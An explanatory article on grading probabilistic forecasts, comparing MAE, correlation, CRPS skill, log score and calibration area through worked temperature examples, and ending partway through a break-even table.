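# Why a probabilistic forecaster can gain skill while losing accuracy

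## What do accuracy, skill and calibration mean for a forecast?

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to all the values an outcome might take, instead of naming one value. Weather services issue such forecasts for temperature, wind and rain. Central banks issue them for inflation, and financial firms use them to judge how much a portfolio might lose. They are harder to grade than single numbers because the forecaster has to get right both where the outcome will probably be and how far from there it might fall. Statisticians and meteorologists have devised many measures for grading them, and one forecasting system can score better than another on one measure and worse on a different one.

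Suppose a forecaster expects tomorrow afternoon's temperature to be 20 °C and describes the uncertainty with a normal distribution (the bell curve) whose standard deviation is 2 °C. This curve is the predictive distribution. Its middle, 20 °C, is the central forecast, which is usually the mean or the median; the two are equal for a bell curve. Its width, 2 °C, is the spread. The curve gives a probability of about 68% that the temperature falls between 18 and 22 °C, and 90% that it falls between 16.7 and 23.3 °C. A weather centre usually gets its distribution by running a simulation of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. Meteorologists call the resulting set of temperatures an ensemble.

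What would make such a forecast good? The meteorologist Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three senses. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, quality is the match between the forecast and what happened, and value is the benefit to someone who makes a decision with it. *Forecast verification*, an online guide that meteorologists maintain, lists the nine attributes into which Murphy divided quality:

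- bias: the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome
- association: the strength of the straight-line relationship between forecasts and outcomes
- accuracy: how closely forecasts agree with outcomes
- skill: accuracy relative to some reference forecast
- reliability: the average agreement between forecast values and observed values
- resolution: how much the outcomes differ when the forecasts differ
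- sharpness: the tendency to forecast extreme values
- discrimination: how much the forecasts differ when the outcomes differ
- uncertainty: how variable the outcomes are, which the forecaster cannot change

Most statisticians now say "calibration" where Murphy said "reliability", and for numerical outcomes they use "sharpness" to mean how narrow the predictive distributions are.

### Measuring the central forecast

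Accuracy concerns the central forecast alone. Write $x_i$ for the central forecast on day $i$, $y_i$ for the temperature that day, and $n$ for the number of days. The usual measures are

$$\text{bias}=\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-y_i),\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_i |x_i-y_i|,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}.$$

Bias is the average signed miss, and some forecasters call it "mean error". The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, whatever its direction. The root mean squared error (RMSE) also measures the size of the misses but gives more weight to the large ones. Correlation is a different sort of quantity:

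$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the forecasts and the outcomes. It measures how closely the two rise and fall together.

*Forecast verification* calculates these measures for ten days of temperature forecasts. The misses, forecast minus outcome, were 6, 2, −3, 2, 4, 3, 1, −2, −4 and −1 °C. The bias is 0.8 °C, so the forecasts were slightly too warm on average. The MAE is 2.8 °C and the RMSE is 3.2 °C. The 6 °C miss on the first day accounts for about a fifth of the total absolute error and more than a third of the total squared error. The correlation is high, at 0.914. Adding 10 °C to every forecast would raise the MAE to 10.8 °C and make the forecasts useless for choosing a coat, but it would leave the correlation unchanged.

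The median of a forecast distribution minimises the expected absolute error and the mean minimises the expected squared error, so Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, pair the absolute error with the median and the squared error with the mean. In a lopsided distribution, such as one for rainfall, the median and mean can be far apart.

Bias, MAE, RMSE and correlation don't depend on a forecast's spread. If two forecasters give the same central temperature every day, they have identical values on all four measures, even if one forecasts 20 °C with a spread of 1 °C and the other forecasts 20 °C with a spread of 8 °C.

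### Scoring the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the absolute error to a full distribution. Matheson and Winkler introduced it in 1976, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Let $F(z)$ be the probability that the forecaster gives to a temperature at or below $z$, and let $y$ be the temperature that occurs. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz .$$

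The symbol $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ equals 1 if the temperature was at or below $z$, and 0 otherwise. At the threshold $z = 18$ °C, the forecaster gives some probability that tomorrow will be no warmer than that. The squared difference between this probability and the 1 or 0 that the outcome produces is the Brier score, a standard measure for yes-or-no forecasts. The integral adds up these squared differences over every possible threshold.

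An equivalent form is often easier to think with:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'| .$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecaster's distribution, and $E$ means the average over draws. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which gives the forecast credit for spread.

A three-member ensemble can be used to check that the forms of the CRPS agree. Suppose the members are 18, 20 and 22 °C and the observed temperature is 21 °C. The absolute errors are 3, 1 and 1 °C, which average 1.67 °C. The average distance between members over all nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself, is 1.78 °C, and half of that is 0.89 °C. The CRPS is therefore 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 °C. In the threshold form, $F$ is 1/3 between 18 and 20 °C and 2/3 between 20 and 22 °C, so the integral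 is $2\times(1/3)^2+1\times(2/3)^2+1\times(1/3)^2=7/9$, which is also 0.78 °C.

If the forecaster gives a single value $c$, every draw equals $c$, so the credit for spread is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, $|c-y|$. The threshold form gives the same result, because the two step functions differ by 1 between $c$ and $y$ and agree everywhere else. The CRPS is also in the units of the outcome, degrees here, so a forecaster can compare a single-valued forecast and a full distribution on the same scale.

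A forecaster who issues a bell curve can't drive the score down simply by making the spread enormous, even though the score subtracts a credit for spread. Ruparell, Hunt, Cloke and colleagues raise this possibility in *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025), a memo for ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. Even when the curve is centred exactly on the outcome, a spread of $\sigma$ makes the first term $0.80\sigma$ and the credit only $0.56\sigma$, so the score still grows with $\sigma$.

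The other common measure is the log score, $-\log f(y)$, where $f$ is the forecast's probability density and $y$ is the outcome. Lower is again better. The log score depends only on the density at the outcome, whereas the CRPS also gives credit for probability placed nearby. An ensemble is a finite set of points with no density, so computing its log score requires fitting a density to the points first.

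The table compares the scores on a single day. The central forecast is 20 °C, the temperature turns out to be 23 °C, and only the stated spread changes. The CRPS values come from the formula for normal distributions in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

| Stated spread (°C) | Absolute error (°C) | CRPS (°C) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.44 | 5.42 |
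| 2 | 3 | 1.99 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.79 | 2.59 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.31 | 3.07 |

Both scores are worst for the forecaster who claimed to know the temperature to within a degree or so, and the log score penalizes that forecaster far more heavily. We can't tell from one day which spread was right. Over many days, if the misses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the forecaster whose spread equals the standard deviation of the misses will have the lowest average on both scores.

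That property has a name. A scoring rule is proper if its expected penalty, worked out under the forecaster's own honest distribution, is lowest when the forecaster reports that distribution. Anyone who reports something else, to look bolder or to play safe, must therefore expect a penalty at least as large, and a strictly larger one if the rule is "strictly proper". In symbols, with $G$ for the honest distribution and $F$ for any other report,

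$$E_G\,S(G,Y)\le E_G\,S(F,Y).$$

The CRPS and the log score are both strictly proper under mild conditions, but many sensible-looking rules are not. Gneiting and Raftery discuss one that adds the squared error of the mean to the stated variance, which seems to reward forecasts that are both close and confident. Suppose a forecaster believes the temperature will be 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The expected penalty is 4 + 4 = 8 for reporting that belief but only 4 + 0 = 4 for claiming certainty at 20 °C, so the rule rewards the forecaster for overstating their confidence.

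The absolute error of the median is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. Forecasters minimize their expected error by reporting the median they believe, and the rest of the distribution they report doesn't affect their score.

### Skill as improvement over a reference

A CRPS of 1.2 °C might be superb in a Siberian spring and poor on a tropical island, where the temperature hardly moves. A skill score adjusts for this by comparing a forecaster with a reference forecast for the same days. The general formula is

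$$\text{skill score}=\frac{\bar S-\bar S_{\text{ref}}}{\bar S_{\text{perfect}}-\bar S_{\text{ref}}},$$

where each $\bar S$ is an average score. A perfect forecast has a CRPS of zero, so for the CRPS this reduces to $1-\bar S/\bar S_{\text{ref}}$. The usual reference is climatology, which gives the long-run distribution of temperatures for the time of year, every year, whatever the weather is doing. If climatology averages 2.0 °C and the forecaster averages 1.2 °C, the skill score is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4. A forecaster who averages 2.3 °C gets −0.15 and would have done better to copy out the almanac. The answer depends heavily on the reference, which can flatter a forecaster or bury one.

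Some people use "skill" for any measure of accuracy or association, including correlation. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Skill* entry begins with a similarly broad definition, then turns to comparison with climatology or persistence (the forecast that nothing will change). Here, skill always means improvement over a reference. The entry builds its skill score from the MAE or the RMSE. Such a score always ranks two forecasters on the same days in the same order as accuracy does, because it is the same error rescaled. Skill and accuracy can rank them differently when the skill score is built from a score for the whole forecast distribution, such as the CRPS.

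Dividing a proper score by a reference can make it improper, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores generally are. For yes-or-no forecasts, however, Murphy showed that the gain from gaming a skill score shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that its 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. In practice, intervals often fail to do this. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) uses this failure as its motivating example and attributes it to misspecified models and approximate computation.

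The basic tool for checking calibration is the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability $p=F(y)$ that the forecaster gave to a value at or below the one that occurred. With a forecast of 20 °C, a spread of 2 °C and an outcome of 23 °C, the PIT value is 0.93. If the forecaster is calibrated, PIT values collected over many days are distributed evenly between 0 and 1, because the outcome should fall below the forecaster's 30% point on 30% of days, and likewise for every other percentage. A histogram of PIT values that piles up at both ends means the forecast distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope usually means bias.

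The calibration area turns the same check into one number. For each probability $p$ between 0 and 1, count the fraction $\hat H(p)$ of days on which the PIT value was at or below $p$. Plot that fraction against $p$. A calibrated forecaster's curve runs along the diagonal, and the calibration area is the area between curve and diagonal:

$$A=\int_0^1\big|\hat H(p)-p\big|\,dp .$$

In practice, people average the gap between stated and observed frequencies over a grid of probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) does this at eleven levels for a toy problem and gets 0.043, or about four percentage points.

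A second version of the plot, common in machine learning, shows how often central intervals at each level, such as 50% or 90%, contain the outcome. *Supervised Distributional Reduction via Optimal Transport and Dependence Maximization* (2026) uses curves of this kind and treats points above the diagonal as under-confidence and points below as over-confidence. The two versions give different numbers for the same forecaster. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve with twice the spread that the forecaster states, the 90% intervals contain the outcome only 59% of the time. The area is then about 0.10 on the PIT version and about 0.20 on the interval version, so areas from two papers are comparable only if both used the same version.

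Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will, by chance, have a small positive area on any finite set of days. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) therefore proposes treating an area as suspicious only when it exceeds half the area of the 95% confidence band around the curve. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) criticizes the area for mixing up the spread of the distribution with its shape. A forecaster with the right standard deviation still gets a poor area if the real misses are skewed or have heavy tails.

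The more serious limitation is that a forecast can be calibrated and still give little information. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. For each forecast, the computer drew a "state of the atmosphere" from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, again with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the state and issued the true distribution. A climatological forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution, with variance 2. Both were calibrated, and their 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% and 90.7% of the time. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, against 4.65 for the climatological forecaster, and its CRPS was 0.56 against 0.78. The ideal forecaster's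 skill score relative to the climatological one was therefore 0.28, which is about the highest possible here because the remaining scatter was unpredictable.

Another forecaster in the simulation, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, was wrong every time. With equal probability, its forecast was centred half a unit too high, centred half a unit too low, or centred correctly but spread too widely. These errors nearly cancel in the PIT values, so in the long run its curve stays within 0.0032 of the diagonal and its calibration area is practically zero, yet its CRPS was 0.61.

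Sharpness is the narrowness of the predictive distributions, regardless of the outcomes. It is worthless by itself, since anyone can state a tiny spread. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the forecaster with the narrowest distributions among those whose probabilities can be trusted. They conjectured, but did not prove, that doing this fully is equivalent to issuing the ideal forecast. The equivalence depends on a demanding notion of calibration, since they also constructed forecasts that pass the PIT check and are, on average, sharper than the true distribution.

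The CRPS and the log score reward calibration and sharpness together, which is why so many people build skill scores on them. In the earlier example, the temperature reached 23 °C. One forecaster had given 20 °C with a spread of 1 °C, missed by 3 °C, and has a CRPS of 2.44. Another had given 19.8 °C with a spread of 4 °C, missed by 3.2 °C, and has a lower, and therefore better, CRPS of 1.90. If days like that are typical, the second forecaster has the larger mean absolute error but also the higher skill score against any shared reference. A forecaster can therefore gain skill while losing accuracy, because skill depends on the whole distribution and accuracy only on its centre.

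## How can four measures each pick a different best forecaster?

A single 23 °C day was enough to reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Even over many days, four common measures can each rank a different forecaster first. Suppose the temperature at a weather station at a given time of year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Four forecasters each issue a bell curve for every day, over so many days that luck doesn't affect their average scores.

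Forecaster A is accurate but far too confident. Its errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 °C, but it states a spread of only 0.3 °C. B's errors are slightly larger, with a standard deviation of 1.1 °C, but its stated spread of 1.0 °C is nearly right. C follows changes in the weather best. Its errors have a standard deviation of only 0.872 °C, which matches its stated spread, but its forecasts have a constant warm bias of 1.5 °C. D is climatology and issues the same distribution every day, centred on the long-run average with a spread of 2 °C.

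We assume that, apart from C's constant bias, the misses are unrelated to the forecasts, so a forecaster is no more likely to be too warm on days when it forecasts warmth. The variance of the temperature, which is 4, is therefore the variance of the central forecasts plus the variance of the misses. A's misses have a variance of 1, so its central forecasts have a variance of 3, and their correlation with the temperature is $\sqrt{3/4}=0.866$.

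| Forecaster | MAE (°C) | Correlation | CRPS (°C) | CRPS skill against D | Calibration area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, overconfident | 0.798 | 0.866 | 0.664 | 0.41 | 0.157 |
| B: slightly less accurate, nearly calibrated | 0.878 | 0.835 | 0.622 | 0.45 | 0.015 |
| C: best at following the weather, 1.5 °C too warm | 1.530 | 0.900 | 1.142 | −0.01 | 0.388 |
| D: climatology | 1.596 | undefined | 1.128 | 0 | 0 |

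The CRPS column averages the standard formula for bell-curve forecasts over all the days. A has the smallest absolute error, C the highest correlation, B the highest skill and D the smallest calibration area, so someone could present any of the four as the best by publishing only one column. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) worry about similar cherry-picking among calibration measures alone. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, they compared 13 of these measures on 26 datasets and found that they often gave contradictory results for the same model.

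### Absolute error and the stated spread

A's average miss is 9% smaller than B's, and someone who wants a single number for tomorrow's temperature should ask A.

A's curve is too narrow. Its 90% intervals reach only 0.49 °C either side of the central forecast, and they contain the outcome on 38% of days. The curve implies that a miss of more than 1 °C should happen less than once in a thousand days, but it happens on 32% of days. B's 90% intervals contain the outcome on 87% of days. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare for the bad days, but the MAE and the RMSE don't measure it.

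### Correlation and Murphy's split

C's warm bias does not lower its correlation, and neither would multiplying every forecast by a positive number. D's correlation is undefined because its central forecast never varies, so the formula divides zero by zero.

In 1988 Murphy showed exactly how much correlation leaves out. Start with the squared-error skill score against climatology, which is one minus the forecaster's mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes. Write $r$ for the correlation, $s_x$ and $s_y$ for the standard deviations of the central forecasts and the outcomes, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for their averages. The mean squared error equals

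$$(\bar x-\bar y)^2+s_x^2+s_y^2-2r\,s_x s_y .$$

Dividing by $s_y^2$, subtracting from one and completing the square gives

$$\text{skill}=r^2-\left(r-\frac{s_x}{s_y}\right)^2-\left(\frac{\bar x-\bar y}{s_y}\right)^2 .$$

The middle term is a penalty for scale, which verification specialists call conditional bias. It is zero when the forecasts vary by the right amount for their correlation, and it grows when they vary too much or too little. The last term is a penalty for constant bias. Since neither penalty can be negative, skill cannot exceed the squared correlation, which is the skill the forecaster would have without either fault.

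For C, the correlation is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 1.8 °C for the forecasts and 2 °C for the temperature, so the scale term is $(0.9-0.9)^2=0$. The bias term is $(1.5/2)^2=0.56$. Subtracting both terms from the squared correlation gives a skill of 0.81 − 0 − 0.56 = 0.25. Both terms are zero for A and B, so their squared-error skill equals their squared correlation, which is 0.75 for A and 0.70 for B.

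Errors of scale can reduce skill as much as bias can. Suppose another forecaster had no bias and the same correlation as C, 0.9, but doubled every departure from the average, so that it forecast 26 °C when 23 °C was the sensible forecast. The scale term would be $(0.9-1.8)^2=0.81$, and the forecaster's skill would be exactly zero.

*Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) applied the split to the anomaly correlation, which weather centres compute on departures from climatology. *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance* (Murphy, 1995) set out which aspects of performance the coefficients ignore. The split has since become routine. The climpred software package for checking climate forecasts includes a function for it, and a verification standard for long-range forecasts on the Met Office website requires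 the numbers needed to reconstruct it, with significance estimates for the correlation, variance and bias terms.

C has a squared-error skill of 0.25 but a CRPS skill of −0.01, which is slightly worse than repeating the long-run average every day (climatology). Part of the gap comes from the squaring. Climatology often misses by a little and occasionally by a lot, and the squares of those large misses dominate its average squared error. C's misses are nearly all moderate, and it comes within 1 °C of the temperature on 28% of days, compared with 38% for climatology. The CRPS is a generalised absolute error, and C's advantage over climatology on absolute error is only 4%.

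The rest of the gap comes from C's stated spread, which doesn't enter the squared-error score. With the bias included, C's RMSE is 1.73 °C, twice its stated spread. Climatology's stated spread equals its RMSE. If C had kept its warm bias but stated a spread of 1.73 °C, its CRPS skill would have been 0.10.

### What a single skill score leaves out

Even a score for the whole distribution is a single number, so different faults can produce the same score. A's CRPS is 0.664 °C, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose errors had a standard deviation of 1.18 °C would get the same CRPS. A has better information than that forecaster but is overconfident.

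Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026) object to single scores on these grounds in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*. They plot the average width of a forecaster's intervals against the average overshoot, which is the distance by which outcomes fall outside the intervals, counting zero for outcomes inside. A's 90% intervals are 1.0 °C wide with an average overshoot of 0.40 °C, while B's are 3.3 °C wide with an average overshoot of 0.07 °C. The interval score, a proper score for intervals, adds the width to 20 times the overshoot at the 90% level, which gives 9.0 for A and 4.6 for B. Looking at width and overshoot separately shows that A's intervals are too narrow.

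Proper scores can also rank the same forecasters differently. On the log score, the averages are 1.52 for B, 2.11 for D, 2.76 for C and 5.27 for A. B is still best, but A drops from second place to last, behind a forecaster who never looks at the weather. For a bell curve, the log score includes the squared miss divided by the squared spread, so A receives a large penalty for an ordinary 1 °C miss. The CRPS grows only in proportion to large misses, so it penalizes A lightly.

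### Where the calibration area comes from

The measure that D wins, the miscalibration area, has two main sources in machine learning. Kuleshov and colleagues proposed the PIT version of the plot for machine-learning models in 2018, but they summarized it with a weighted sum of the squared gaps between the stated and observed frequencies, not an area. *Methods for comparing uncertainty quantifications for material property predictions* (Tran, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) used calibration alongside accuracy and sharpness to judge models that predict how strongly molecules stick to catalyst surfaces. Chemists and materials scientists took up the miscalibration area from there. Engineers were already using a similar "area metric" to validate computer simulations, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*.

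The squared version shows a much larger gap between A and B than the area does. With eleven equally weighted levels from 0 to 1, the score from Kuleshov and colleagues is 0.25 for A and 0.003 for B, a ratio of nearly a hundred. The areas are 0.157 and 0.015, a ratio of about ten.

For an unbiased forecaster with bell-curve misses, the area has a simple closed form. Let the misses have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the forecaster state $k\sigma$, with $k$ below 1. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve and $\varphi$ for its density. If the outcome lies $z$ true standard deviations above the central forecast, the PIT value is $\Phi(z/k)$. This is at or below $p$ whenever $z$ is at or below $k\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the calibration curve is

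$$H(p)=\Phi\big(k\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\big).$$

The curve runs above the diagonal for $p$ below one half and the same distance below it on the other side. The area is therefore twice the upper half. Substituting $w=\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives

$$\text{area}=2\int_{1/2}^{1}\big(p-H(p)\big)\,dp=2\left[\frac38-\int_0^\infty \Phi(kw)\,\varphi(w)\,dw\right].$$

The remaining integral is the probability that, of two independent draws $w$ and $v$ from the standard bell curve, $w$ is positive and $v$ is less than $kw$. Plot the pair as a point on a plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely, so the probability is the share of a full turn that the region covers. The region is a wedge from straight down to the line $v=kw$, an angle of $\pi/2+\arctan k$, and its share is $1/4+\arctan(k)/2\pi$. Hence

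$$\text{area}=\frac14-\frac{\arctan k}{\pi}.$$

A has $k=0.3$, which gives an area of 0.157, and B has $k=1/1.1$, which gives 0.015. An unbiased forecaster's area can't exceed 0.25, however overconfident it is, so A is well over halfway to that limit. When $k$ is above 1, the formula's sign flips and the area is $\arctan(k)/\pi-1/4$. Stating half the right spread or double it therefore gives the same area, 0.10.

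Bias moves the whole curve to one side of the diagonal. C's forecasts run warm, so its PIT values crowd towards zero, and the area is one half minus the average PIT value. For a forecaster with bias $b$ and a correctly stated spread $s$, that comes to $\Phi\big(b/(s\sqrt2)\big)-1/2$, or 0.388 for C. C's stated spread exactly matches the scatter of its misses, yet its bias gives it the largest area in the table. The score from Kuleshov and colleagues is therefore not fully separate from accuracy, although Wibbeke and colleagues class it as a measure of stated uncertainty alone.

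### Two versions of the area

Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, describe the measure from Tran and colleagues in its central-interval form. For an unbiased forecaster, the area in this form is exactly twice the area in the PIT version, because outcomes can fall outside a central interval at either end. A's area becomes 0.314 and B's becomes 0.030.

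The doubling rule fails for a biased forecaster. C's area is 0.388 on the PIT version but 0.301 on the central-interval version, where A's is 0.314. Whether A or C looks worse calibrated therefore depends on the version, so papers must specify which one they use.

The sign of the area also means something different in each version. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* notes that the sign can show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, although it recommends other calibration checks ahead of the area. This works for the central-interval version, where A's curve lies below the diagonal throughout. In the PIT version, A's signed gaps cancel to zero, and the sign shows the direction of a bias instead.

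Cancellation can also happen between groups of forecasts. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* simulated errors that were 25% too large for forecasts with a stated spread below 5 and 20% too small for those above 5. Each half had an area of 0.07, which is what the doubled formula gives at $k=0.8$. When pooled, the errors followed the expected bell curve almost perfectly.

### The objection from uninformative forecasts

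D's perfect area reflects a known limitation of the measure. Kuleshov and colleagues noted that a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution is calibrated but not very useful, and they proposed a measure of sharpness to go with their plot. Levi, Gispan and colleagues went much further in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019), arguing that a forecaster can pass the test with spreads that vary from day to day but are unrelated to the real uncertainty.

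The proof uses outcomes drawn from a standard bell curve. Each day the forecaster draws a random number from the same curve, drops its sign and uses it as the width of a Cauchy distribution centred on zero. (A Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve with far heavier tails.) The width carries no information about that day's outcome. But the ratio of two independent draws from a standard bell curve follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the outcome divided by the width does too. The PIT values are therefore perfectly uniform, and the calibration area is zero.

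Levi and colleagues saw the same thing in an experiment. They generated 50,000 data points whose noise grew with the input and trained a neural network to predict the centre. They then assigned each prediction a spread drawn at random between 1 and 10. They used 6,000 separate points to apply the recalibration method from Kuleshov and colleagues, which adjusts stated probabilities to match past frequencies. The calibration curve lay almost exactly on the diagonal, but the recalibrated spreads were still unrelated to the true ones.

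Their alternative is the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which sorts forecasts into bins by stated spread, compares the typical stated spread with the RMSE in each bin, and averages the relative gaps. Random spreads fail this test badly, but climatology still passes. Each of the four forecasters here always states the same spread, so all its forecasts fall in a single bin. The ENCE is 0 for D, 0.10 for B, 0.99 for C and 2.33 for A. Levi and colleagues anticipated that a constant spread could pass, so they added a second number for how much the stated spreads vary, which is zero for all four.

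Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Wibbeke and colleagues found that the ENCE was one of the two most dependable measures in their tests. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues had earlier compared four measures on four synthetic datasets and favoured the score from Kuleshov and colleagues.

### Reading the area beside a proper score

The usual reply to Levi and colleagues is that the area is a diagnostic and shouldn't be used alone to rank forecasters. A proper score penalizes the forecasts in their examples. The forecaster with random Cauchy widths is perfectly calibrated, but its average log score is 1.90, worse than the 1.42 for climatology on the same outcomes. Sharpness is a less effective supplement to the area. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* notes that no threshold separates a sharp method from an unsharp one. A forecaster can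 also shuffle its spreads at random among the days without changing their average. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) adds a check that would detect the shuffling, which is to discard the least confident predictions and see whether the average error falls.

In *Uncertainty Toolbox* (2021), Chung, Char and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network four times on 200 synthetic points, minimising a different proper score each time, and tested the results on 100 more. The network with the lowest MAE, 0.566, had the worst calibration error, 0.092. The network trained on the log score had a calibration error of 0.057, practically level with the best, although its MAE was 0.852 and its CRPS was the worst of the four. It fitted part of the curve badly, but its intervals were wide enough to cover the error. The four proper scores alone ranked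 the networks in three different orders. This was a single run on a small test set, so the narrow gaps mean little, but the log-score network's errors were far larger than the others'. Chung and colleagues concluded that people should look at several measures together.

Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, do this by reporting both the area and a rescaled log score. A score of 0% means that the stated spreads are no better than one constant spread equal to the model's RMSE, and 100% means that every stated spread equals the size of the actual error. The rescaled score compares spreads for a given set of central forecasts, so it can't replace a skill score against climatology when the central forecasts differ.

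The CRPS skill and the area work well together for comparing the four forecasters at the weather station. D has zero on both, so its probabilities are calibrated but carry no information beyond the long-run average. B has the highest skill and an area of 0.015, so restating its probabilities would improve its forecasts little. A has a skill of 0.41 and an area of 0.157, which suggests that it has more information about tomorrow's temperature than its stated probabilities convey.

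## How much worse can the central forecast get before the overall score falls?

Forecaster A's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 °C and B's have 1.1 °C, yet B has the better CRPS. B's errors could have been even larger and its CRPS would still have been better than A's. For bell-curve forecasts, a short formula gives the exact limit on their size.

### The expected CRPS of a bell-curve forecast

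Suppose a forecaster has no bias, its errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and it always states a spread of $ks$. The stated spread is right when $k$ is 1, overconfident when $k$ is below 1, and underconfident when $k$ is above 1. We can derive the expected score by averaging the earlier form of the CRPS, $E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$, over outcomes as well as draws. This uses the fact that a bell-curve quantity with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average absolute value of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) uses the same fact to derive the expected CRPS of weather ensembles.

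In the first term, the draw $X$ scatters around the central forecast with standard deviation $ks$, and the outcome scatters around it with standard deviation $s$. The two scatters are independent, so their variances add, and the gap $X-y$ has variance $s^2(1+k^2)$. Hence

$$E|X-y|=s\sqrt{1+k^2}\,\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

In the second term, both draws scatter with standard deviation $ks$, so their gap has variance $2k^2s^2$ and an average size of $2ks/\sqrt\pi$. Half of that is $ks/\sqrt\pi$. Subtracting gives

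$$\text{expected CRPS}=\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}\Big(\sqrt{2(1+k^2)}-k\Big).$$

If $k=0$, the forecaster states no uncertainty and the expected CRPS is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}=0.798s$, which is the MAE. If $k=1$, the bracket equals 1 and the expected CRPS is $0.564s$. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives $\sqrt2\,k=\sqrt{1+k^2}$, whose only solution is $k=1$, so the expected CRPS is lowest when the stated spread equals the true spread.

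If two forecasters have normally distributed errors and calibrated, constant spreads, the CRPS is the same multiple of the RMSE for both, so the two measures rank them in the same order. Jewson's *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* makes the same point about temperature forecasts: under these assumptions, the RMSE fully describes their skill. When errors are normal and spreads are constant, a less accurate forecaster can have the better CRPS only if its rival misstates the spread.

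### Break-even ratios

Let a calibrated rival have errors with standard deviation $s'$, so that its CRPS is $0.564s'$. The two scores tie when

$$\frac{s'}{s}=\sqrt{2(1+k^2)}-k .$$

This is the break-even ratio. When the rival's errors are larger by less than this factor, its MAE and RMSE are worse but its CRPS is better.

The rival's errors can be up to 41% larger than those of a forecaster that states no uncertainty, a ratio of 1.41, before its overall score is worse. The ratio is 1.18 at $k=0.3$, 1.08 at $k=0.5$ and 1.16 at $k=2$. Overconfidence can never raise the ratio above 1.41, but underconfidence can raise it without limit, and the ratio passes 1.41 once the stated spread exceeds 2.83 times the true spread.

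A has $k=0.3$, so a calibrated rival could have errors of up to 1.18 °C and still match A's CRPS. B is slightly overconfident, which lowers its limit to 1.17 °C. B's errors are 1.1 °C, below that limit, so its CRPS is 6% lower than A's even though its errors are 10% larger.

B's misstated spread barely raises its CRPS. Near $k=1$, the CRPS rises by a fraction of about $(k-1)^2/4$, so a spread that is 10% too narrow or too wide raises the score by only about a quarter of one percent. Improving the stated spread can therefore offset a large loss of accuracy only if the old spread was badly wrong.

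### The same calculation for the log score

For a miss of size $e$, the log score of this forecaster is $\log(ks\sqrt{2\pi})+e^2/(2k^2s^2)$. The average of $e^2$ is $s^2$, so the expected score is

$$\log(s\sqrt{2\pi})+\log k+\frac{1}{2k^2}.$$

A calibrated rival's expected score is $\log(s'\sqrt{2\pi})+\tfrac12$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\frac{s'}{s}=k\,\exp\!\left[\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1{k^2}-1\right)\right].$$

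| Stated spread ÷ true spread ($k$) | Break-even ratio, CRPS | Break-even ratio, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 47 |
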